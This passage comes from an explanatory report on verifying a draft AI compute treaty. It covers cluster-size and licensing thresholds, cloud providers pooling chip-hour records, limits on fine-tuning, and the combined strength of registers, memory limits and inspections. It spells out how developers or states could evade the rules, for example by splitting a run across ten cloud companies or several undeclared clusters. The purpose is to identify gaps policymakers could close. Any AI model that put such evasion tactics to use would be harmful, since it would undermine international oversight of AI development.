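| Miotti and colleagues | About 100 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | About 200 |
| Aguirre | About 1,000 | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | About 20 |

An evader would need far more sites to break either of the looser bans, even though each site could be much larger. But both proposals also require a license for training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and this rule would be weak. Two clusters below Miotti and colleagues' limit could together exceed that level, and one cluster below Aguirre's limit could exceed it alone in about five months. Treaty designers therefore need to choose the cluster limit and the licensing threshold together.

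### Sharing records between cloud companies

A developer who rents chips leaves records with the cloud company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers these records usable now, since companies already log the type and number of chips, the hours of use and the network traffic for billing. In one set of tests, software recognized AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, but the customers were not trying to deceive anyone. Accuracy also falls when a run is divided among several companies.

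One proposal in the survey would have each company count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold. An H100 running at 40% of its 8-bit peak speed performs about 2.85 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the draft treaty's ban corresponds to roughly 350,000 chip-hours. A warning at half that amount would catch a customer who did the whole run with one company. But a customer who divided the run equally among ten companies would use only 35,000 chip-hours at each, the equivalent of renting 16 chips for three months, and no company would raise a warning.

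To catch this kind of compute structuring, companies would have to pool their records, as Seferis and Fist propose, and those records would have to cover even moderate use. Pooling fails if a company or country refuses to take part. The survey found that identity checks are straightforward within one company but that coordination between companies is difficult.

Cloud rules also don't cover developers who own their chips. Barnett therefore suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent instead. The draft treaty would let owners of small covered clusters move their chips to a declared data center and use them remotely. Both policies would leave fewer chips in private hands and make cloud records more complete.

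### Can anyone check a limit on fine-tuning?

The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models is the easiest rule for small clusters to break, because a single undeclared cluster can reach it within about three months.

At declared sites, inspectors could check the rule reasonably well. Developers would need approval for any run above 10²² FLOP and would have to show inspectors the code and data. Inspectors could also ask for copies of the model during training.

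Elsewhere, inspectors would have to infer the amount of training compute from the finished model. Its parameters could reveal which published model it came from, but they don't show how many operations the further training used, and better training data can produce the same improvement with less compute. Inspectors might therefore be able to prove that a model had received more training, but not that the training exceeded 10²³ FLOP.

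The draft's definition of a training run is also ambiguous. It is unclear whether compute from several runs on the same model is added together, so a developer could claim that two runs of 6 × 10²² FLOP are both legal. The definition includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the model's practice attempts, which can use most of the compute, count toward the total. The drafters could settle each question by adding one sentence.

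The memory limit is more useful against fine-tuning downloaded models than against training new ones. Two nodes with 50 A100s each would have enough memory to train all the parameters of a model like DeepSeek-V3, while an evader who respected the new limit would need six nodes. Smaller downloaded models still fit into one node, so enforcing a limit on fine-tuning them outside declared sites depends almost entirely on someone reporting the violation.

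### Do several weak rules make a strong one?

Rahman concludes that no single measure would stop a determined government, but that chip registers, memory limits, whistleblower programs, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would together make distributed training detectable again. The measures reinforce one another, because a memory limit or register that leads an evader to use more nodes also creates more purchases to trace and more people who might talk. MIRI goes further in its blog post, calling it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such a network secret.

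Combining measures helps more when they fail for different reasons. If four independent measures each have a 30% chance of exposing a run, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If the same circumstances defeat all four, the chance stays close to 30%. A private evader faces fairly independent risks, since a supplier, a bank or an employee might each report the project. A government that makes its own chips and uses staff with security clearances can reduce most of these risks at once. Rahman's ratings reflect this, with none of the paper's six measures scoring above "medium" against a state.

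Rahman's colleagues are more doubtful. Scher and Thiergart, writing before the draft treaty, warned that even modest progress in distributed training could force a treaty body into very invasive monitoring. They judged that a government could easily afford an extra cost of 30% to divide a run among 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. They also found that most of the verification methods they examined would need years of development, although inspectors with physical access could often replace the missing technology. Barnett, writing in August 2026 after the amendment, said only that a memory limit "might be sufficient". If it was not, the remaining options would be smaller clusters, intelligence work, and internet traffic monitoring, which a competent evader could defeat.

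Scher co-wrote both the draft treaty and the more pessimistic report, so the two documents don't represent opposing sides. The optimism is most justified for private networks training at around 10²⁶ FLOP, which need tens of thousands of chips and many workers. The doubts are stronger for a state that wants to exceed 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, since it would need only a few hundred chips, so a register would have to be almost perfect.

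Some of the stronger measures would also take longer to introduce than a secret run would last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop controls inside chips, and another four years before enough chips had them. Barnett therefore recommends that governments start before they agree on any treaty, by finding existing stocks of chips and requiring new chips to have location checks that owners cannot switch off. Barnett warns that once untracked chips have spread widely, governments may be unable to reverse the spread.
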